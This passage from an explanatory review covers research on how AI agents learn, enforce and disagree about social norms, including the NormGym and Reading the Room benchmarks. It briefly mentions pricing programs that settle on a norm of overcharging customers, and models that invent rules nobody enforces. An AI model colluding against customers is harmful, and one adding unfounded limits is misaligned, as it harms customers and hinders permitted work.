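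- With two taboos, eating one particular harmless berry had the same effect.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one taboo, they first learned to punish marked agents and then to avoid the berry that got them marked. With two taboos, they learned both behaviours better and spent less time poisoned. They ate more forbidden berries than the single-taboo agents early in training, as expected with twice as many to avoid, but fewer later.

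Köster and colleagues suggest that the taboo on the harmless berry gave agents more practice at punishing. Punishment also stayed more accurate in populations with two taboos, which did not relapse into punishing unmarked agents as some populations with one taboo did. The advantage of having two taboos tended to be larger when the game had more players, more types of berry or a slower poison, although it did not grow steadily with any of these.

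The extra practice lost the group many points. Each justified punishment takes 20 points from the group as a whole, equal to five healthy berries, and each mistaken one takes 55. Poison reduces the value of each later berry by 3 points, so a punishment that prevents one poisoning makes up for the lost points after seven berries. Punishing someone for eating the harmless berry prevents no poisoning, so it benefits the group only through what agents learn from it. This probably explains why the groups with two taboos scored significantly more only in the third and fourth of ten training periods. Once agents in both groups could punish competently, the second taboo provided little further useful practice.

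A larger team published a later version of the work in 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, which reported that the extra taboo improved overall returns. In the 2020 experiments, the program supplied the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded the punishers. These experiments therefore show how an arbitrary norm can help a group learn enforcement, but not how a group would come to adopt one.

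### Norms among language-model agents

Language-model agents can state, discuss and change norms. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had them fish in a shared lake. The agents knew they would die if their payoff became negative, but they were given no formula relating their fishing to their payoff or to the state of the lake. In each round, each agent chose how hard to fish and whether to punish another agent. It then revised its personal rule, proposed a rule for the community and voted on the proposals.

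The lake could hold 300 fish, and fish bred fastest when it was half full. At that level, they could replace 45 fish per round in the rich environment, or 4.5 for each of ten agents, but only 15 in the harsh environment, or 1.5 each. Agents started with either an altruistic rule, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as taking as much as possible before others did. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish ran out or any agent starved.

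In the harsh environment, groups running on the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they started out altruistic. Groups running on smaller models overfished and collapsed early whatever their starting rule. In the rich environment, groups running on smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved while fish were still plentiful. Whether a norm of restraint helps a group survive can therefore depend on the environment.

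The choice of model affected survival more than the starting rule did. In the rich environment, differences between models explained 28% of the variation in survival, while starting rules explained 2%. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups lasted about 30 rounds. In sample runs, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents began with a rule of maximum effort. The DeepSeek-R1 agents had cut the target to 0.6 by round 10, while the GPT-4o agents took until round 30. The DeepSeek-R1 agents later raised the target slightly and added penalties and support for struggling villagers. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the ranking is out of date, but the choice of model may well still shape a group's norms.

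Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what made groups last. Groups that could neither vote on a shared rule nor learn from their peers' results lasted 16 rounds on average. Learning from peers alone raised this only to 18, perhaps because the agent that does best in the short run is often the one that overfishes. Voting alone raised the average to 27, and to 38 for groups that started out selfish. But voting alone did little for GPT-4o groups, which lasted 17 rounds.

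In a separate simulation with simple rule-based agents, the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds, and cooperation quickly collapsed. The test of social maintenance requires this kind of intervention. The researchers did not switch off punishment for the language-model agents, so it is unclear whether those groups kept to their rules because of punishment or because the models tend to follow any rule in their instructions.

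*MoltNet* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where most communities had recognisable styles of posting. When messages in a machine-readable protocol spread into other communities, agents complained in 21 of the 30 affected communities that discussed them, and in 30 of 60 communities that discussed them but had received none. These complaints look like enforcement, but they count as social maintenance only if they change what agents do. Anagnou and Salge warn that language-model agents may apologise and promise to improve, then carry on as before.

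### Harmful norms

A norm can be stable and good for everyone who follows it while harming people outside the group. The pricing programs' norm, for example, raises profits at customers' expense. Other norms harm some of the group's own members, or harm all of them a little, as when a group settles on a crop nobody prefers.

An agent that learns norms from what others do will learn the harmful ones too. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) describe this in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* as deriving what ought to happen from what does happen. Such an agent may also preserve norms that people are giving up. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of robots that learn from children's stories, whose parenting norms may be ten or twenty years out of date.

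Designers can try to steer which norms emerge. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes EvolutionaryAgent, a system in which designers choose the initial norms and the direction in which they change. Agents that conform more closely to the norms are more likely to reproduce, so their strategies spread. This gives designers a lot of control, but if they choose a bad direction, the resulting norms will be bad too.

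Woodgate and colleagues instead apply the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which gives priority to whoever is worst off. An agent's reward rises by 0.4 when its action improves the worst-off agent's position and falls by 0.4 when it passes up a chance to do so. The researchers call this a self-directed sanction and compare it to happiness or guilt. It works more like a violation cost than an ordinary sanction, because no other agent has to react.

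They tested the idea with four agents in a community garden where some plots grew more berries than others. Agents could pick berries only on their own plots but could throw them to each other. With the added concern, more agents adopted the habit of throwing spare berries to a neighbour in poor condition when they themselves were healthy. The well-being of the worst-off agent, measured roughly as the number of days it could still survive, rose from 7.2 to 10.8. The group's total well-being rose from 51.5 to 59.8, and inequality halved. But the worst-off agent did not eat significantly more berries. The comparison agents also received a reward for throwing berries, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen among purely selfish agents.

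Any single principle of fairness can recommend something that seems wrong. Maximising total welfare, as utilitarians propose, can sacrifice a minority, and pure equality can leave everyone with less. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, therefore average the self-directed sanctions from three principles: raising total welfare, helping the worst off and reducing inequality. Each principle can give +1, 0 or −1. Suppose an agent eats a berry that it could have thrown to a hungrier neighbour. If this raises total welfare (+1), leaves the worst-off agent unaffected (0) and increases inequality (−1), the average is zero and the agent does not penalise itself.

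They compared this method, called PriENE, with single principles in a game where each agent could collect only one colour of berry and some colours were more plentiful:

| Principle | Inequality (0 = equal) | Berries, worst-off agent | Berries, whole group | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.1 | 95.1 |
| Highest total | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.1 | 100.6 |
| Help the worst off | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.5 | 106.2 |
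| Equality | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.8 | 94.8 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.6 | 106.9 |

PriENE comes first or second in every column, which no single principle does. But its leads over the runners-up are small, and these are preliminary results from one simple game. The agents that tried only to help the worst off barely did so, with 2.09 berries against 2.06 for self-interested agents. This matches the garden experiment, where the worst-off agent's consumption hardly changed. Averaging the three principles can also reward an action that harms the worst-off agent, if the other two principles favour it. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention a stricter alternative, in which an action receives a negative sanction if it fails any one principle.

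Both methods require each agent to know how well all the others are doing, the kind of private information that public sanctions were meant to make unnecessary. They also count only the well-being of the agents in the game. Pricing programs with these sanctions might divide their profits more evenly, but they would still overcharge customers unless a designer included the customers' well-being in the calculation.

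## How well language models learn an unfamiliar group's norms

Language models can predict many social norms before they join any group. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared several models' predictions with Americans' judgements of everyday behaviour. The models predicted the average judgements more accurately than the vast majority of people did, and GPT-5's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in those averages.

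A test with familiar norms therefore can't show whether a model can learn norms. A model that joins the back of a simulated queue may have inferred the rule from the behaviour of others, or it may have been trained on text about queues. Familiar games raise the same problem. Anagnou and Salge point out that if a model is told it is playing a public goods game, the game was probably in its training data.

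Researchers avoid this by inventing norms that no model can know in advance, such as a café that forbids moving on every third turn or a group that says "drendal" instead of "and". Human groups also enforce many arbitrary norms, so these tests are less artificial than they look. Two appeared in autumn 2026: *Reading the Room* in October and *NormGym*, by Li and colleagues, in November. Both put a language model into a group with a hidden norm, but they give different impressions of how much models copy whatever they see.

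### Fifty hidden norms

NormGym is a grid world with ten layouts, including a café, a library and a post office. Six to ten agents share each layout, and the colour of an agent's shirt shows which of three social groups it belongs to. A fixed planning program controls every agent except the newcomer. At each step the newcomer moves one cell or waits. It must reach a place such as the counter or a seat, then leave through a door.

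Each community enforces one of 50 norms, which fall into four families:

- *Access* (12 norms) limits where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave through the left door.
- *Procedure* (11 norms) limits how or when they may act. For example, agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
- *Coordination* (16 norms) prescribes the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag or a staircase.
- *Allocation* (11 norms) divides up seats, doors and space. For example, agents in orange sit at the top left and agents in green at the bottom left.

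An agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 20 for a violation, 5 for a collision and 0.1 for each step. A single violation cancels the reward for both goals, so an agent that knows the norm has nothing to gain by breaking it. The test therefore mainly measures whether agents know the norm and provides little evidence about why they comply.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. Li and colleagues tell it to infer the group's norm and explain that a red cross marks a violation. At every step it writes down its best guess and how confident it is. It then uses its last guess, which it can no longer revise, in three test episodes in the café and three in a layout it has never seen.

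In every test episode, the shortest route breaks the norm. For example, if nobody may leave through the bottom door, the newcomer first has to sit close to that door. A program that always takes the shortest route therefore completes every task but breaks the norm every time. The main measure, *joint success*, is the share of episodes in which the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm.

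### What the models achieved

The table gives joint success in percent. The first five columns of figures are for the café, and the last is for unseen layouts.

| Model | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | Unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
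| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm closed about five-sixths of the gap to a perfect score, so most of its failures occurred because it hadn't learned the norm. The rest were failures to follow a norm it had been given, mainly in the procedure and allocation families, where it had to count turns or track who was sitting where. Li and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for Opus 5.

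Opus 5's lead comes entirely from the 48 episodes with a queueing norm, where it succeeded in 32 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 10. In the other 102 episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead, with 56 successes to 51. Each family has only 11 to 16 norms, so a different selection of norms could easily change the models' ranking.

The two best models did only slightly worse on unseen layouts. This suggests that when they succeeded in the café, they had usually learned a rule they could apply elsewhere, rather than just memorising a safe route.

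Four smaller models, with roughly 8 to 11 billion parameters, scored between 0% and 3.3%. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models learn norms, because they often couldn't complete the task at all. They also got in other agents' way, which lengthened those agents' routes and lowered their rewards.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also did badly, even after a million training steps on each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one version completed every task in the café but broke the norm in more than 90% of episodes. With the penalties, it waited on 55% of its steps and rarely reached a goal. Neufeld's Pac-Man agent similarly stayed in its starting position to avoid a violation.

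The human score of 88% in the café means that at least one person succeeded on 22 of the 25 norms. Each of the 50 participants tried two norms, so about four people attempted each norm, and Li and colleagues counted only the best performance. If all participants had the same independent chance of success, a chance of only about 41% would be enough to produce this score. The result shows that people can solve the tasks, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check. It is still unknown whether a typical person would do better than Opus 5.

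### Learning from their own violations

The stronger models' guesses about the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking it and being penalised. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score each guess from 1 to 7 for how closely it matched the true norm. Thirty people checked 300 of these scores and agreed with about 70% of them.

The newcomer learned more from its own penalties than from other agents', and hardly anything from seeing others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. Any one of these moves was enough to refute the inferred norm, because NormGym penalises every violation immediately. The model dropped it only when one of its own moves was penalised at step 96.

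By contrast, the Bayesian learner in the orchard learned mainly by watching others comply. Human participants in NormGym also said they relied mostly on watching others, or about equally on watching and on their own mistakes.

Part of the models' weakness may come from how Li and colleagues set up the test. The prompts describe the newcomer's own penalties in words, and its memory keeps up to five older ones. Other agents' penalties appear only as crosses in the picture of the current step, so the newcomer loses track of them unless it mentions them in its reasoning. A person looking at the same screen can remember them. The timing of violations also matters, because a newcomer is more likely to break the norm when its guess is wrong, and a wrong guess has more room to improve. A version of the test that recorded everyone's penalties in the same way would show how much of the difference remains.

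### Rules that nobody enforces

The models' guesses also included rules that didn't exist. Li and colleagues split each final guess into separate rules and compared them with the true norm. Opus 5 often listed four or more. Nothing in the true norm supported 43% of its rules, and another 29% only repeated general instructions such as avoiding collisions. GPT-5.6 Sol listed fewer rules, and 34% of them were correct or partly correct.

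For one queueing norm, Opus 5 correctly described where to join the queue and when to move forward, but wrongly added that agents had to leave by a particular route and keep out of certain areas. The orchard learner similarly adopted about two false norms for every real one.

Opus 5 still had the highest joint success, probably because most of its extra rules did little harm. An agent that avoids an area for no reason may take a longer route, but it reaches its goals and breaks no real norm. Needless rules could do much more harm where tasks are harder or time is short.

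### Attempts to train norm learning

Li and colleagues tried to teach norm learning to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained a separate version for each family of norms, using 33 norms in total, and tested it on the other 17. They compared four training tasks, all of which gave the model a record of what had happened so far in an episode:

| Training task | Accuracy on the task before training | Accuracy on the task after training | Joint success in NormGym |
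|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose an action that complies | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Both choosing and judging | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model became much better at each task it practised, but the practice helped it little when it had to learn a new norm on its own. The best result was seven successes in 51 episodes (13.7%). After training, its beliefs still hardly changed when it saw how other agents behaved or which of them received penalties.

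One likely reason is that the training used single moments from an episode and rewarded the model for one correct answer, with the relevant history already provided. A newcomer in NormGym has to keep an accurate belief over 200 steps and look for informative evidence, and the training rewarded neither.

The comparison between training tasks is also uneven. Before the main training, Li and colleagues had most versions of the model imitate successful episodes, but the version that only judged other agents' moves skipped this step. Its score of zero may therefore reflect a worse starting point. Even the untrained models twice this size scored almost zero, so it is unclear from these results whether the same training would help a model as capable as Opus 5.

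### A debating group that ignores outsiders

In *Reading the Room*, a newcomer running on the small model Gemma-3 4B joins a group of two agents running on GPT-5 nano to discuss hard multiple-choice questions. All three agents answer each question, then discuss it for three rounds, during which they can read each other's reasoning and revise their answers.

The members follow a hidden norm about how to write. If the newcomer's last message follows the norm, they share their reasoning. If not, each replies only "No response." This exclusion is a sanction because the newcomer answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning. The reply gives no hint about what was wrong. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often over 50 questions.

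Of the 48 norms, 38 are ordinary writing instructions, such as including a light-bulb emoji, opening with "Great question!" or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten involve made-up words, such as a rule that members must begin every message with "gramblix".

The researchers first tested a newcomer that could remember its last ten discussions but had no procedure for learning norms. It rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet, and it answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that memory alone isn't enough to learn the norm. But they never mentioned norms in the newcomer's instructions. They told it only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others were unwilling to engage, so it may not have been looking for a rule.

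### Four kinds of norm-learning module

The researchers then added a normative module, a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the members see it. The 2024 module for choosing between chieftains looked for an authority whose rules the group enforced. The new modules try to find the rule itself, and they do so in four ways:

- *Direct Edit* shows a language model some of the members' past discussions and has it edit the draft to match them. It never states a rule.
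- *Infer + Edit* has the model summarise the norm in a sentence or two, then edit the draft to fit that summary.
- *Contrastive* compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal, and looks for what distinguishes them.
- *Theory of Mind*, the method that judges each member's beliefs, teaching and enforcement separately, combines these judgements into one rule.

Direct Edit did best on average, following the norm in 61% of rounds. Infer + Edit's success rate depended heavily on the language model that ran it: 63% with Gemma 4 31B, 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. A wrong summary spoils every message the module edits afterwards, whereas Direct Edit can reproduce a pattern it cannot describe.

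Compliance also varied with the kind of norm. The modules followed norms about inserting a symbol or fixed phrase 61% of the time, but followed norms about using a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time. Some differences had no obvious cause. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but did so with the equally meaningless "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

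These rates depend on both learning a norm and being able to follow it. For example, a module may infer that "true" must appear exactly twice and still use it the wrong number of times. NormGym separates the two abilities by including a condition in which the model is told the norm, which the main comparison in *Reading the Room* lacks.

Some of the prompts also conflicted with the norms. The Theory of Mind prompts contain an instruction to ignore differences in length, but a few norms set a word limit. The Contrastive module's editing prompt requires plain text without special characters, but about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. Some of the variation between modules may therefore come from the wording of their prompts rather than from how they learn.

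### Copying habits that don't matter

*Reading the Room* found *over-imitation*, which means copying behaviour that nobody enforces. The researchers gave individual members their own habits in addition to the shared norm. In one group, the norm required a lightning symbol, but members also habitually used a star, the word "side" or the made-up word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module inferred that every message had to contain all four.

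The better a module followed the norm, the more it tended to copy the irrelevant habits, and in many cases it copied them more often than it followed the norm. The two modules that take refusals into account, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied the habits somewhat less but still had the problem.

Copying all of the members' habits is a sensible way to join the discussion when those habits are harmless. But a newcomer that does this is never refused, so it never learns which feature matters. To find out, it would have to experiment by leaving features out. With four candidates, two messages would be enough. The first would omit two features, and the members' reaction would show which pair contained the norm. The second would omit one feature of that pair to identify the norm. None of the four modules plans such experiments. The researchers recommend that future designs consider whether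 a message would still have been refused if it had lacked a particular feature.

The Theory of Mind module also received the members' messages without clear labels for who had written them. This made it hard to detect that only one member used a star, which would have been good evidence that the star was optional.

The researchers then tested what happens when copying uses up a limited resource. They limited the newcomer to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out twelve numbered steps. Young children copy unnecessary actions less when copying uses up something they need, and a competent newcomer should likewise have skipped these habits.

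Instead, both the newcomer's accuracy and its rate of following the norm fell steeply with almost every module. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, both fell by more than half. The drops were largest with the modules that had copied most before, which suggests that these modules kept copying and ran out of words. But this evidence is indirect, and long habits also fill the transcripts with irrelevant text, which may have made the real norm harder to spot.

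### Why the two tests disagree about copying

Li and colleagues found much less copying. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% and gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The habit was using the same door in some communities and pausing after each move in others. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the whole norm.

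The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Li and colleagues | *Reading the Room* |
|---|---|---|
| Model that infers the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | Weaker models, the best being Gemma 4 31B |
| Who has the extra habit | All background agents | Individual members |
| Sign of a violation | A red cross just after the offending move | A refusal to answer the whole message |
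| What copying involves | Waiting or taking a different door | Adding a symbol or word, or in the costly version a long passage |
| How the researchers detect copying | Lower joint success, or a stated belief in the habit | The habit appears in the newcomer's message |

The last difference probably matters a lot. A newcomer in NormGym that paused after every move would need about twice as many steps but could still reach both goals without a violation and get a full score. Joint success can therefore miss the kind of copying that *Reading the Room* counts.

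The feedback also makes NormGym easier than the debating group. If the newcomer skips a pause and no cross appears, this shows that the pause is optional. In the debating group, a refusal applies to a whole message, which may lack both what the norm requires and several habits, so the refusal may not show which omission caused it.

Choosing eight norms that the model had already mastered also made a good result more likely. Even so, the model's performance fell on two of them, both of which forbade using a particular door. In one case, it took the other agents' pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and giving way. This error and the many spurious rules in the models' final guesses suggest that NormGym's models also read too much into what they saw, and that the two studies' findings differ less than their main conclusions imply.

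How much the model's strength matters is less clear. In *Reading the Room*, better norm-followers copied more, so a stronger model might just be better at imitating. But GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than any model that ran a module there. Researchers would need to run the same model through both tests to find out.

### Whether the model looks for a norm

NormGym's prompts state that the group has a norm, whereas the newcomer with only a memory in *Reading the Room* had to infer this. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) measured how much such a hint helps. They wrote 38 group chats in which the members follow an unstated norm, such as answering yes/no questions with a single word or responding to bad news with practical advice instead of sympathy. Each chat contains two or three examples of the norm and no sanctions. The model then writes the next message.

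Without a hint, the eight models followed the norm in 33% of the chats on average. Mentioning that the conversation might contain a repeated pattern or norm raised the average to 46%, but its effect varied enormously:

| Model | No hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
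| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 could evidently infer most of these norms but often didn't act on them until someone suggested looking for them. The memory-only newcomer in *Reading the Room* may have failed for the same reason. But a hint was not enough for models like GPT-5.5. Gemini's score warrants some caution because a related Gemini model judged the answers, though Winiarek and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they rescored them with Claude Opus 4.8.

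Gemini's result also complicates NormGym's finding that models learn almost nothing from watching others comply. With the hint, Gemini followed 84% of the chat norms after two or three examples of compliance. In NormGym it reached only 24%, although it could watch others for 200 steps. The chats are easier because the model can see the whole conversation and the norms concern familiar things such as apologising or giving advice. Models can therefore learn from others' compliance in some settings, but they don't do so reliably when the norms concern movement in a shared space.

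Jacniacki and Bilski found a similar divide between models when the chat continues and members react to mistakes. They ran 1,000 conversations with each of six models. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected itself or backed down after 84% of sanctions, compared with 58% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the norm in a smaller share of their later messages when they had seen more examples of it before their first mistake. The four open-weight models showed no such effect.

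Even so, all six models had trouble with norms that went against their usual style. They complied 99% of the time when the group used first names or other informal address, but only 64% of the time when it expected formal address. Testing with invented norms prevents a model from succeeding by recalling a familiar rule, but habits from training can still make an unfamiliar rule harder to follow.

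By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models than those tested in NormGym and *Reading the Room*. The newer models may do considerably better, but no results for them on either study's tests appear to have been published.

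## Cooperation between agents that hold different norms

In a test such as NormGym, a newcomer has to learn the one norm its group already enforces. But if two companies train agents separately and the agents then meet, each may bring its own norm, and neither has a reason to see itself as the newcomer. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that are willing to cooperate but disagree about what is fair. These agents have no shared history in which to converge on one norm, as groups whose members learn together can.

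### A maximiser meets an equaliser

Their simplest example is a version of a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Every evening two agents each choose a concert, without knowing the other's choice, and they enjoy it only if they meet there. One agent, the maximiser, follows the norm of making the total payoff as high as possible. The other, the equaliser, follows the norm of equal shares. The maximiser's payoff comes first in each cell:

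| | Equaliser chooses Bach | Equaliser chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Maximiser chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The maximiser chooses Bach because a total of 5 is better than 4. The equaliser chooses Stravinsky because each agent then gets 2. They go to different concerts every evening, and both get nothing. Either agent would do well with a copy of itself, and neither is cheating, since neither gains when they go to different concerts.

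Each agent nevertheless seems to the other to be violating a norm. The maximiser sees a partner that insists on Stravinsky as wasting part of what the two could earn together, while the equaliser sees a partner that insists on Bach as demanding four-fifths of the gains. Punishment doesn't help either, because each agent would punish the other by doing what it was already doing. The maximiser can hold the equaliser's payoff to at most 1 by always choosing Bach, and the equaliser can hold the maximiser's to at most 2 by always choosing Stravinsky.

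Agents with a built-in dislike of inequality can make a similar mistake. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) points out that when roles pay differently, such an agent may punish a cooperating partner for earning more. It proposes measuring each agent's reward against the range of rewards that agent could have received. In the concert game, dividing each agent's payoffs by its best possible payoff gives 1 and 0.5 at Bach, and 0.5 and 1 at Stravinsky. Both concerts then have the same total payoff and the same lower payoff, so the two norms no longer conflict. But this works only if both agents accept the rescaling, which is itself a view about what is fair.

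### Which games leave room for disagreement

An outcome is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Stastny and colleagues classify cooperation problems by whether they have several efficient equilibria and whether the agents rank these differently:

- In a simple social dilemma, such as the prisoner's dilemma, there is one obvious way to cooperate.
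- In a *pure coordination problem*, there are several efficient equilibria and the agents don't mind which one they reach. An example is the concert game with payoffs of 1 each at either concert.
- In a *symmetric bargaining problem*, the agents prefer different equilibria but their positions mirror each other. The payoffs might be 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other.
- In an *asymmetric bargaining problem*, the agents prefer different equilibria and their positions are not mirror images, as with the maximiser and the equaliser.

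These types can overlap, because agents in a bargaining problem may also have an incentive to defect. In Vinitsky and colleagues' berry field, half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, so it is close to a symmetric bargaining problem, but agents can also free ride.

A symmetric problem has a natural solution. If both agents can see the same fair coin, they can let it choose the concert, and each gets 2.5 on average. Asymmetric problems have no solution that every reasonable norm recommends. To show this, Stastny and colleagues represent norms as *welfare functions*, which score each outcome according to the agents' payoffs. The norm is then to bring about the outcome with the highest score. Three well-known welfare functions each favour a different arrangement in the maximiser and equaliser's game:

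| Welfare function | Bach (4, 1) | Stravinsky (2, 2) | Fair coin (3, 1.5 on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Lower of the two payoffs | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Product of the payoffs | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

The full definition of a norm also includes a rule for detecting deviations and a policy for punishing them, so these norms have sanctions too.

Welfare functions can still rule out some demands. Suppose one equilibrium gives the first agent 15 and the second agent 10, while a second equilibrium gives them 1 and 11. The second agent prefers the second equilibrium, but its total, minimum and product are all lower. No impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which agent gets which payoff, would select it.

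### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents and then swapped partners between pairs. In *self-play*, an agent plays with the partner it trained with. In *cross-play*, it plays with a partner from a separate training run.

They used two learning algorithms. One, LOLA, accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes what its partner learns, and has no explicit norm. The other, a form of tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward. It switches to punishment when it detects that the partner has departed from the cooperative policy.

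Two of their four games were ordinary social dilemmas. The other two, a repeated concert game and a new game with coins on a grid, were asymmetric bargaining problems. In the coin game, agents can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one of them gains more from it. Each agent can also collect "disagreement coins" of its own colour by itself. Taking only cooperation coins gives the highest total payoff, but a norm that penalises inequality lets the agent that gains less occasionally take a disagreement coin.

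In the social dilemmas, agents generally cooperated with partners from other training runs. In the bargaining games, cooperation fell slightly between agents with the same norm and sharply between agents with different norms. LOLA agents failed in the concert game even though nobody had given them a norm, because different training runs had settled on different concerts. Two developers could therefore build agents that disagree without choosing a principle of fairness.

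In the coin game, tit-for-tat agents also treated some of their partner's fair moves as defection and punished them. The agent that gained less took a disagreement coin because its norm allowed this, and its partner retaliated.

### Accepting more than one norm

A *norm-adaptive* policy can follow different norms in different circumstances. Stastny and colleagues built one by giving the tit-for-tat agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one norm from the set. If its partner behaves differently, the agent checks whether the partner is following another norm. If so, it draws a norm at random from its set and tries again. It punishes only behaviour it identifies as defection.

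If the maximiser and the equaliser both switched to the other's concert, they would miss each other again. If each instead draws at random from two norms, they have a 50% chance of meeting each time and need two draws on average. In the concert game, coordination failed only between agents whose sets had no norm in common.

The table shows scores from the coin game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two norms. The rows show the norms of the agent in one position, and the columns show those of the agent in the other.

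| | Total only | Inequality-averse only | Both norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both norms | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pair, an inequality-averse agent and one that maximised the total, scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 if the inequality-averse agent also accepted its partner's norm, and to 0.91 if the total-maximising agent did so instead. Making both agents adaptive brought no further improvement.

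The same two norms scored 0.92 when the agents swapped positions, probably because the inequality-averse agent then gained more from cooperation coins than its partner did. It was willing to let its partner take disagreement coins, but the partner didn't want to. So agents with different norms can cooperate well when neither has reason to do what the other forbids.

These agents had considerable help because they chose from a short list of norms the researchers supplied and knew each other's reward functions. An agent that didn't know its partner's rewards would find it much harder to tell whether the partner had a different idea of fairness or was just selfish.

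### Why flexible agents are easier to exploit

An agent that accepts more norms can cooperate with more partners, but a stubborn partner can take advantage of this. In the concert game, suppose each agent either insists on its own norm or accepts both. If both accept both, they are equally likely to settle on either concert. Their expected payoffs per evening, once they have settled, are then:

| | Equaliser accepts both | Equaliser insists on Stravinsky |
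|---|---|---|
| Maximiser accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Maximiser insists on Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent does better by being flexible when its partner insists. When its partner is flexible, insisting gives the maximiser 4 instead of 3 and the equaliser 2 instead of 1.5. The agents therefore still disagree, but now about which of them will be flexible. With these payoffs, each agent expects to gain by insisting if it thinks its partner has less than a one in three chance of insisting. If both think so, both insist and get nothing.

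An agent could compromise by accepting both norms but drawing its favourite more often, though this can delay agreement. If its partner always sticks to the other norm, an agent that draws each norm half the time needs an average of two draws to reach agreement, while one that draws its favourite 90% of the time needs an average of ten.

Stastny and colleagues argue that the trade-off is fundamental and derive a limit on what agents can achieve without accepting it. Suppose each norm is an equilibrium and each agent follows its own. The maximiser cannot get more than 2 from a partner that follows the equal-shares norm. If it could, it would gain by departing from that norm, which would then not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, the equaliser cannot get more than 1 from the maximiser. These limits hold however well the agents communicate. A policy that does better against partners with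 other norms is no longer in equilibrium, and in that sense it is exploitable.

The limit is only an upper bound. Stastny and colleagues also prove that in some repeated games, agents with different norms can end up punishing each other indefinitely, even though each agent's policy is optimal by its own norm.

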